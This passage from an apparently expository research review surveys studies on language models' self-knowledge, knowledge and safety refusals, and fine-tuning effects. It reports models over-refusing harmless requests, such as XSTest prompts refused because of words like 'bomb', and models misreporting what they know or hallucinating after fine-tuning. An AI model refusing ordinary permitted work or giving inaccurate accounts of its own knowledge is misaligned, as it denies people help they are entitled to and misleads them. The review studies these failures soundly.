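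In one case where the predictors could see the target's answer as well as the question, Llama 3 70B judged its own answers much less well than Qwen2.5-72B did (AUROC 0.788 compared with 0.875). Qwen was more accurate on MMLU (83.5% compared with 78.3%), so it was more likely to know the right answer. A stronger outside model may therefore be more useful for catching a model's mistakes than the model's own judgement.

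Xiao and colleagues then trained a general predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average than eight predictors each trained on one model's record. It also predicted the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 compared with 0.853).

Some of this success comes from judging whether the answer looks right. But the general predictor was also about two points more accurate than the separate ones when it saw only the question, as we'd expect if the same questions are hard for different models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models learn to estimate confidence from records of past performance and don't need introspection to do it.

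### Questions on which models disagree

This conclusion may be too strong, because most of their test questions can't distinguish self-knowledge from shared difficulty. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at the questions that can.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Probes predicted whether a target model would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used those of another model that had processed the same question.

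On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its accuracy better than another model's activations did. Gemma's activations had a small advantage in predicting its own accuracy on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' accuracy, so they may represent questions better. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

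Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the target and the outsider had different results. They didn't retrain the probes because the target is always wrong on these questions when the outsider is right, so a retrained probe could predict whether the outsider was right and reverse the answer.

An advantage now appeared on the factual questions, for all three models and all three datasets. The next table comes from a follow-up that made the test harder by adding the larger Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outsider. The last column shows the AUROC from the model's own activations minus the AUROC from the best outsider's activations, averaged over layers and given as a range across the four target models.

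| Dataset | Questions on which two of the smaller models differed | Self-advantage on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 16–23% | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 16–18% | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| Mintaka (facts) | 20–24% | 0 to 0.032 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 25–30% | −0.011 to −0.004 |

The advantage was statistically significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the outsiders' activations predicted the three smaller models' accuracy better than those models' own activations did at most depths. These comparisons used only about 140 to 220 problems per pair of models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

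The advantage on factual questions is consistent but small. The published differences imply that probes on the models' own activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, even at the best layer. Once shared difficulty no longer helps, a probe can barely predict, before a model answers, whether it will be correct.

The questions on which models differ may be unusual in some way that favours a model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues reply that unusual questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outsiders' probes lost much more accuracy. But selecting questions by the outsider's result puts its probe at a particular disadvantage. In the 100-question example, an outsider that uses its own knowledge as a guide is right about 80 questions but wrong about all 20 on which the models differ. Its probe could therefore lose accuracy even if the target's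 activations contained no special information.

This objection casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its existence. An outsider's activations can mislead a probe in this way only if they contain information about what the outsider knows, beyond shared difficulty. Each model was tested in both roles, so the results still suggest that language models contain model-specific information about factual questions. A third model whose results were not used to select the questions would be a fairer outsider.

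### Where the advantage appears

On factual questions, a model's own activations gave no advantage in the early layers. An advantage became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, around layers 10 to 15, and grew in later layers. This pattern would make sense if the advantage came from recalling facts, since early layers mostly process the wording, which is the same for every model.

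The self-advantage could also come from familiarity, because a name may have appeared much more often in one model's training data than in another's. To test how much names and nouns matter, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only those words. Probes on the target's own activations kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of what a probe detects on factual questions therefore doesn't depend on which fact the question asks for. But the test used the full question sets, so it doesn't establish whether the self-advantage also depends on familiarity.

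In mathematics, no layer gave a consistent self-advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines how hard it is, and that any capable model can detect this structure. The strong overlap that Bao and colleagues found in mathematics fits this explanation. But the probes read the models' activations before any reasoning, so they would not have detected private information that a model might gain about its chances of success while working through a problem.

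### Using a signal without privileged access

The steering experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that an internal confidence signal affects whether a model abstains, but this doesn't imply that the signal contains information an outsider couldn't get. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why with the example of sentiment analysis. A model has to use its internal activations to label a review as positive, but nobody would call this introspection, because the sentiment is in the text.

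Outsiders can sometimes also predict labels that researchers derive from a model's activations. In one earlier experiment, researchers gave a model example sentences labelled according to its own activations, and the model then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, which represent the words before the model's layers process them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model, so its success was not evidence of privileged access.

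Abstention could work the same way. A model that declines to answer when a name seems unfamiliar is using an internal signal, but Cheang and colleagues' results with Wikipedia page views suggest that an outsider might make nearly the same predictions from the name's popularity. The model could still be state-tracking, since its refusals would change if training made the name familiar. Whether another model can predict a behaviour depends partly on how similar the two models' knowledge is.

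*Masked by Consensus* has the opposite limitation. Its probes detected model-specific information, but the experiment didn't test whether the models use it. Researchers could find out by isolating whatever gives a model's own activations their advantage on disputed questions, steering it, and checking whether the model abstains more or less often.

Information can also be specific to a model and still be available to outsiders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, kept records of models' graded attempts at earlier tasks. To estimate the chance that a new answer was right, they looked up how often the model had succeeded on similar tasks where it had stated similar confidence. They also showed the model this record, asked it to restate its confidence, and averaged the restated figure with the past success rate.

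Zhang and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing only tasks on which three other models had the same success rate. The method still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, about 0.05 better than the model's original stated confidence. Three models give a coarse measure of difficulty, so some differences in difficulty probably remained. But when they substituted another model's record on the same tasks, the estimates got worse on five of six datasets, by 0.03 to 0.06. The record therefore contained information specific to the model, although any outsider could have read it. Similarly, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) find that models predict their own behaviour no better than outsiders with the same evidence.

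Models' stated confidence seems to follow how famous a subject is more than whether they know the particular fact. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident when they had known the specific fact beforehand, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. The paper describes this as genuine but weak introspective access. However, some facts about obscure subjects are easier for every model, so the small correlation could partly reflect how hard the facts are.

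## Refusing harmful requests and refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline a question it could answer, because it judges the request harmful. These refusals are often worded the same way as refusals for lack of knowledge. "I'm sorry, I can't provide that phone number" could mean that the model doesn't have the number, or that it won't help a stranger call someone at home.

A knowledge refusal should depend on whether the model can answer, while a safety refusal should depend on what the user is asking for. If training teaches a model a private person's phone number, the model should stop saying it doesn't know the number but still refuse to give it out. So a safety refusal that stays the same when the model's knowledge changes is not a failure, nor is it evidence that the model's "I don't know" follows a fixed rule. It also doesn't show whether the model has the answer.

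A fixed rule for safety refusals is acceptable if it depends on what the user is asking for, not just on alarming words.

### One dataset for both refusals

Researchers have mostly studied refusals of harmful requests and refusals for lack of knowledge separately, using questions that differ in topic and style, which makes the two hard to compare. Standard chat models add to the difficulty because they learn the two behaviours from different data, often at undisclosed stages. An internal difference between the refusals could simply result from that training.

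*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove both problems using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In the paper's example, the knowledge question asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, and the safety question asks for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office, which a model can reasonably provide.

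They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, with the same settings throughout. They analysed the three original and three tuned models, and kept only the sets on which all six refused and answered as intended.

The tuned models were already chat models that refused some requests, so the protocol gave them all the same additional training without erasing the effects of their earlier training. A more serious limit is that the "knowledge" questions concern fictional or unverifiable things. No model can answer them, so they test whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions, and the study can't show whether a model would stop refusing a question if it learned the answer.

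### What the two refusals share

For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the controls from those on the refused questions, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the best-matching layer, a quarter to halfway through the network, the similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. The extra training lowered it slightly in all three families. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, the similarity was 0.78 and 0.72.

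The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the similarity itself, because a similarity of *c* gives a projection of √((1 + *c*)/2). Even two unrelated directions (*c* = 0) would have a projection of 0.71.

Some of the similarity may come from the subject matter, because the instructions for writing both kinds of control favoured public institutions and official contacts. Both directions may therefore partly reflect a shift away from those subjects. Steering is better evidence that the directions concern refusal, because adding either one generally made the tuned models refuse more of the harmless, answerable controls. The effect was large in Llama and small in Gemma.

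Son and colleagues then trained probes to tell refused questions from their controls. A probe trained on safety questions classified 80–86% of the knowledge questions correctly, while one trained on knowledge questions was right on only 58–63% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. But the knowledge probe was about 95% accurate on knowledge questions, so it may have relied on an easy cue that the safety questions lack, such as an invented name. The known-entity features in Gemma 2 could provide such a cue.

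They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the final layers, the shared direction favours words like "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". A component specific to knowledge refusals also stays near zero until late in the network. However, the difference in how well the probes transferred already appeared in the early layers, so the models carried some information about the kind of question well before the end. There is good evidence that a shared direction pushes models towards refusing, but much less that they commit to refusing before specifying why.

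### Training one refusal affects the other

The same project produced behavioural evidence that the two kinds of refusal interact. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after different kinds of refusal training. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe requests written to look unsafe.

| Refusal training added | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) |
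|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% | 62.9% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% | 57.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% | 61.8% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% | 46.6% |

Safety training nearly doubled the share of trivia questions that Llama refused. The share of correct answers fell by almost as much, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Llama seems to have become more ready to refuse rather than better at recognizing what it doesn't know, although its lower MMLU score suggests that the training also made it somewhat less capable overall. Trivia refusals rose in Qwen and Gemma too. Knowledge training made Llama and Qwen refuse many more harmless prompts, but Gemma, which had refused 83% of them before the training, refused fewer.

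The models refused 66–84% of the harmless prompts when knowledge training came last, compared with 15–32% when safety training came last. Son and colleagues think that training on safety first suppresses answering in general. A simpler explanation may be that the safety data is partly meant to teach models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, and later "I don't know" training could undo that. Training order didn't change the probe results, which remained lopsided in all three families.

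### Alarming words in harmless requests

Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, can show what safety refusals respond to. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example from XSTest: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A model that refuses to answer has reacted to the word "bomb" without accounting for the rest of the sentence.

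Such a refusal shows that something about the prompt misled the model, but not which part. For each of eight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that the model refused and replaced one word with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. It changed by at most 2 points when they replaced a word that they expected to have no effect. The synonym didn't change the request, so the difference must come from the wording.

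They also appended single words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Ten words that their method had identified as especially alarming, mostly sexual or violent terms and slurs, raised refusals by 37 points more than neutral words did. This is weaker evidence of a surface trigger, because the model treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all of its refusals, and a request that ends with a slur may well look different in substance.

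Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examined how training could create these triggers. If a developer pairs a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusal with theft, but also with filing cabinets, documents and the phrase "explain the steps". The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything, then tested it on harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests, such as how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. The refusal rate on these rewrites rose from about 4% to 100% when the training set contained only refusals, but that model could have learned to refuse everything. When the training set also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, the model refused 71% of the rewrites and 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original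 details.

In a further comparison, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary requests in the training data with 248 harmless ones modelled on the harmful examples. Refusals on a difficult set of harmless prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%, and the model still refused 92–98% of harmful requests. The new examples broke the link between wording and refusal. Similarly, a training example about an obscure chemist whose thesis title the model had memorised would break the link between rare names and "I don't know". But the first model had also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, so it was refusing far more than its triggers can explain.

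### Current rates

Over-refusal rates vary with the model and the test. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the benign requests in Anthropic's evaluation, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requests Opus 4.5 refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics.

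*SSP-Bench* (2026) tested models on newly generated questions near the boundary of what is acceptable. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family refused 16–22% of them. Across all the models, questions about hate and discrimination drew the most refusals (16.3%), while questions about illegal activities drew few (3.3%). Models that scored higher on safety tended to over-refuse more (rank correlation 0.84). We'd expect this if developers mostly adjust a general readiness to refuse. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

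A refusal may not come from the language model itself, in which case it can't show what the model has judged or what it knows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has additional classifiers that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, including a number of harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts ranged from harmless to potentially dangerous, so these aren't over-refusal rates. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to the company's access system rather than the models' weights.

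### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

When a model refuses a harmless request, it may have misclassified the request as harmful, or it may have refused despite classifying it as harmless. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between these cases. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that the chat template adds after the request.

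When the model refused harmless prompts, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless prompts. By the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those for other refused prompts. The activations had apparently represented these requests as harmless before the model refused them. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

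To test the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, it replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not, which suggests that the refusal direction doesn't carry the judgement of harm. When the model was given a harmless request without the added question, adding either direction could make it refuse. This suggests that a judgement of harm normally contributes to refusal.

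In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal, because "No" answered the question. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words that express refusal. The same could be true of the direction that knowledge and safety refusals share, in which case they would have little in common beyond phrasing. Kazei's steering results in Qwen3-1.7B, which mostly changed how a reply began, show that a direction can work this way. But Son and colleagues found the closest match in the first half of the network, which is rather early for choosing words.

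A harm score computed from a model's activations may also reflect the model's plan to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats such a score as a weighted sum of the two and argues that the weights can't be recovered from the score. Zhao's results partly answer this concern, because the score didn't group harmless prompts that the model refused with harmful ones. A score that mostly reflected the plan to refuse would have done so.

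*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions in a model's activations for refusal and for moral judgement more broadly. At the point where the model begins its reply, the two directions had a similarity of 0.10 in OLMo 3 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 it was 0.32, not far below the 0.42 that could arise by chance. Activations vary in relatively few ways at this point, so chance similarities are high and the test could miss a moderate link.

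Swapping parts of OLMo's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests gave more direct evidence. OLMo's refusals depended on a narrow representation of harm, while its moral judgements drew on much more than that representation. Llama's refusals seemed to use broader moral information, so the result may not hold for other models.

OLMo's moral representations formed during pretraining, but its refusal direction formed largely during later training and had only a weak precursor in the base model (a similarity of 0.155). The familiarity signal in Gemma 2 also seems to predate chat training. Post-training may build a shared refusal mechanism and connect it to separate, earlier signals for harm and unfamiliarity. That would explain why the two kinds of refusal look alike inside a model and why training one affects the other, but none of these experiments traced both signals to the same mechanism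 in a single model.

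## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know, such as their own records or recent news. If the model's refusals track what it knows, it should then start answering questions about those facts and keep declining questions it still can't answer.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-M, a Google base model, on short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and sixteen randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right with all ten sets.

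They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 questions and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned the known facts first. Its accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned only a few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well (*R*² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

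Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points (8.3 × 0.5). With one such set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Accuracy on highly known test facts could fall much further, from 95.6% to 55.8% when all the training facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training set, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

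Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Schulman had warned that supervised fine-tuning could teach this habit. In a small follow-up, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know", and accuracy on attempted questions stopped falling.

However, the main experiment measured wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, not whether the model had become less likely to decline questions it had never been able to answer.

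### Forgetting facts and forgetting to refuse

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same drop in newer models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it had reliably known fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but held steady when the training set contained only known facts.

They compared three explanations for the damage. If training teaches the model a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever they are about. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how similar they are.

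Researchers taught models made-up facts about either name-like strings, such as the invented city "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning the locations of invented cities led to errors about real ones like Milan, and these errors increased sharply with the number of new facts. Learning facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

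This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. But it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, because the test questions were again ones the model had known. A model could also learn to guess only on questions that resemble its training questions, and a question about a random identifier is not much like one about Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. This result doesn't show whether interference or a new habit of guessing caused the loss, because the penalty would limit both.

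*Stick to What You Know* measured refusals directly in a controlled experiment. Its training sets for Qwen3 4B all had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but differed in how many of the answers' factual claims the base model could already recall. The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the rest |
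|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference must come from the answers. The answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. A better explanation is that unknown claims taught the models to answer some prompts without the necessary knowledge, so lack of knowledge no longer predicted when they should refuse. Kang and colleagues' random "I don't know" labels also broke the link between refusing and not knowing, but in a different way.

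Teaching a model new facts can therefore make it forget things it knew. It can also make the model stop declining questions it never knew the answers to.

### Whether the model still registers its ignorance

A model that stops declining to answer questions may have lost the internal signal that led it to decline, or it may still have the signal but no longer act on it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that the signal survives. They fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to admit ignorance.

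The researchers then trained probes to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and these worked well in every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so both models represented the distinction in much the same way. When they trained the fine-tuned model on "I don't know" examples, much of its lost behaviour returned within about 60 steps.

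The probe result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The unanswerable questions came from FalseQA and rest on false premises, so no model can answer them. The probes show that the fine-tuned model still distinguished faulty questions from sound ones, but not that it tracked which ordinary facts it knew. A classifier given only the wording of the questions might also separate them well.

The quick recovery is weak evidence too, because models can learn to refuse in very few steps, as Wang and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. Some of the recovery may also come from the model refusing more questions of every kind. Longer training on "I don't know" examples raised the model's F1 score on FalseQA from 57% to 69%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct, so a model that refuses everything scores 67%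 if half the questions are unanswerable. The gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

Shi and colleagues also developed a repair method, honesty-critical neurons restoration. It first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task, using 128 examples of each. The estimate, *s*, is the average squared gradient of the loss, which is large if small changes to the neuron's weights would affect performance. The method then ranks neurons by

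*s*<sub>honesty</sub> × log(*s*<sub>honesty</sub> / *s*<sub>task</sub>)

A high score means that a neuron matters for honesty but not much for the task. The method selects the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each layer, then narrows this selection to the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It restores these neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their original weights, then adjusts the restored weights to work with the parts that remain fine-tuned.

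Restoring the selected neurons with the adjustment raised the average gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions from 31.1 to 42.6 points across five tests, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% to 30.3%). Restoring randomly chosen neurons with the same adjustment gave a gap of 36.3 points, and restoring the selected neurons without the adjustment gave 33.1. The selection helps, but the selected neurons are less distinctive than the method's name implies. The repair also doesn't show that the signal had survived, because restoring the old weights could bring back a lost signal as well as a suppressed one.

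### Displaced activations

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on invented facts, or on news from the first half of 2025, until the models could repeat nearly all of them. Human raters then judged the models' replies to other questions that the models shouldn't have been able to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, neither model ever replied that it didn't know.

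One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended. The original Llama answered that it had no information, but after fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

The researchers attribute the change to displaced activations. *Don't Make It Up*, an earlier account of the same method, calls the lost ability "ignorance awareness". When they plotted the original Llama's final-layer activations, known and invented facts formed separate groups. After the model learned one set of invented facts, a second set it had never seen became indistinguishable from the facts it knew.

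This need not contradict the probe results, because the plot shows only a few directions in the final layer, while a probe can use any direction and can read earlier layers. The final-layer activations also determine the next word, so they are bound to change when a model switches from declining to answering. Shen and colleagues prove that small changes in these activations can change abstention only slightly, but the activations could also change a lot without affecting abstention.

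A better test would be to train probes on every layer of their models to separate invented facts the models were taught from invented facts they were not. Because the fine-tuning would determine which of these facts the models knew, this test would also avoid the problem with false premises.

The paper's own method, SEAT, limits the displacement in two ways. It updates only a random 20% of the weights. It also copies each training example, replaces the subject with an invented name, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from how the original model does. With both, Llama learned the new facts almost perfectly and acknowledged its ignorance on 95.4% of the unanswerable questions. That figure was 80.6% with only the restricted updates and 63.0% with only the swapped names.

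A model trained this way answers questions about what it has just learned and declines others, as a state-tracking model should. But the swapped names teach it to treat a taught name differently from an unfamiliar one, so it may be relying on familiarity with the name. Asking it about an untaught detail of a taught subject would help to show whether it is tracking what it knows or only recognizing the name.

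### Scoring self-reports with *d*′

The evidence so far concerns abstention. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also trains self-reports, pairing its direct question with its "Do you know?" question. The model answers the two in separate conversations, so it can't base its self-report on its answer to the direct question.

Raw alignment is the share of questions on which the self-report matches the result, meaning the model says "yes" and answers correctly or says "no" and answers incorrectly. This score can mislead because a model with 90% accuracy gets 90% alignment just by always saying "yes".

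The paper therefore uses *d*′ ("d-prime"), a measure from psychology:

*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(hit rate) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model responds yes when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it responds yes when its answer is wrong. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and *d*′ is the difference between the two positions. A hit rate of 69% is 0.50 above the middle and a false-alarm rate of 31% is 0.50 below it, so *d*′ is about 1.0. If the model responds yes 90% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong, *d*′ is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. Always responding yes also counts as 0, however accurate the model is, because the two rates are equal.

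The table shows results on TriviaQA. The hit and false-alarm rates follow from the paper's published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 42.9% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 41.9% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 35.7% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 51.2% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

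Gemini's raw alignment was 90.7%, below the 92.7% that always answering yes would have scored. It reported knowing the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong.

### Rewarding a correct answer and an accurate self-report

The training method is called Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment, or ESMA. Its reward depends on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
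| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If a model has probability *p* of being right, saying yes earns 2*p* on average and saying no always earns 1, so it should say yes when *p* is above one half. Rewarding only the match between the two replies doesn't work, because a model can get a perfect score by failing every question and saying it doesn't know. One model did almost exactly this, replying "I don't know" to every direct question.

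In each of 750 rounds, ESMA makes 32 copies of the model, adds small random changes to their weights, and scores each copy on 256 questions. It then moves the model towards the changes that did best:

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* + (*α*/32) Σ *F<sub>i</sub>* *ε<sub>i</sub>*

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the random change in copy *i*, *F<sub>i</sub>* is how far that copy's reward was above or below average, and *α* sets the step size. The paper uses this approach because ordinary training can't easily assign one reward to replies from two separate conversations. But GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, also raised *d*′ considerably, to 0.70 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.87 in the 3-billion one.

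In the smaller model, the hit rate stayed at 58% while the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, so the model had not simply started saying no more often. Some of the improvement probably came from making better use of an existing signal. Before training, the probabilities behind its yes and no replies already separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that equals a *d*′ of about 0.63, much higher than the 0.20 for its actual replies. After training, the AUROC was 0.75, equivalent to a *d*′ of about 0.96.

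The training also affected abstention, although ESMA never rewarded it. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly or rightly declined on 78% of questions, up from 60%. By contrast, R-Tuning, which trains models on labels for what they don't know, lowered *d*′ from 0.44 to −0.24 in a base version of the smaller model.

### Testing self-reports on invented facts

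To test whether self-reports follow a change in knowledge, which TriviaQA questions can't show, the researchers used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. ESMA therefore never trained the model to judge whether it knew the fictional facts.

| Stage | Accuracy | *d*′ | Raw alignment | Alignment if it always said no |
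|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.2% | 98.6% |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.9% | 48.4% |
| After ESMA | 51.09% | 0.65 | 49.0% | 48.9% |

Learning the facts greatly improved the model's accuracy but barely changed *d*′, which went from 0.23 to 0.20. The first value means little because the model got so few answers right, but the second is low for a model that now knew about half the answers. The published figures imply that it said yes on at least 45% of questions, up from about 23%, but it hardly distinguished the facts it knew from those it didn't. Fu and colleagues similarly found that models' judgements did not automatically improve with their accuracy.

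The paper takes the later rise to 0.65 as evidence that ESMA linked self-reports to newly acquired knowledge. But raw alignment fell to 49.0%, almost exactly what the model would have scored by always saying no. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the accuracy and alignment figures together require that

0.5109*H* − 0.4891*F* = 0.0006

For *d*′ to be 0.65 as well, *H* has to be about 0.13% and *F* about 0.01%. If all three figures describe the same replies, the model said yes to fewer than one question in a thousand and denied knowing almost every fictional fact it had learned. By comparison, a copy that went through ESMA without first learning those facts said yes to 38% of TriviaQA questions.

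Such a *d*′ is unreliable because it depends on only a few replies. The model was usually right the few times it said yes, which could reflect a real but weak signal. An AUROC based on the underlying probabilities would be more informative because it doesn't depend on the model's threshold for saying yes. The paper reports one for TriviaQA but not for the fictional facts. ESMA may have caused the denials by tying "yes" to a signal that is strong for facts from pretraining but not for newly taught ones.

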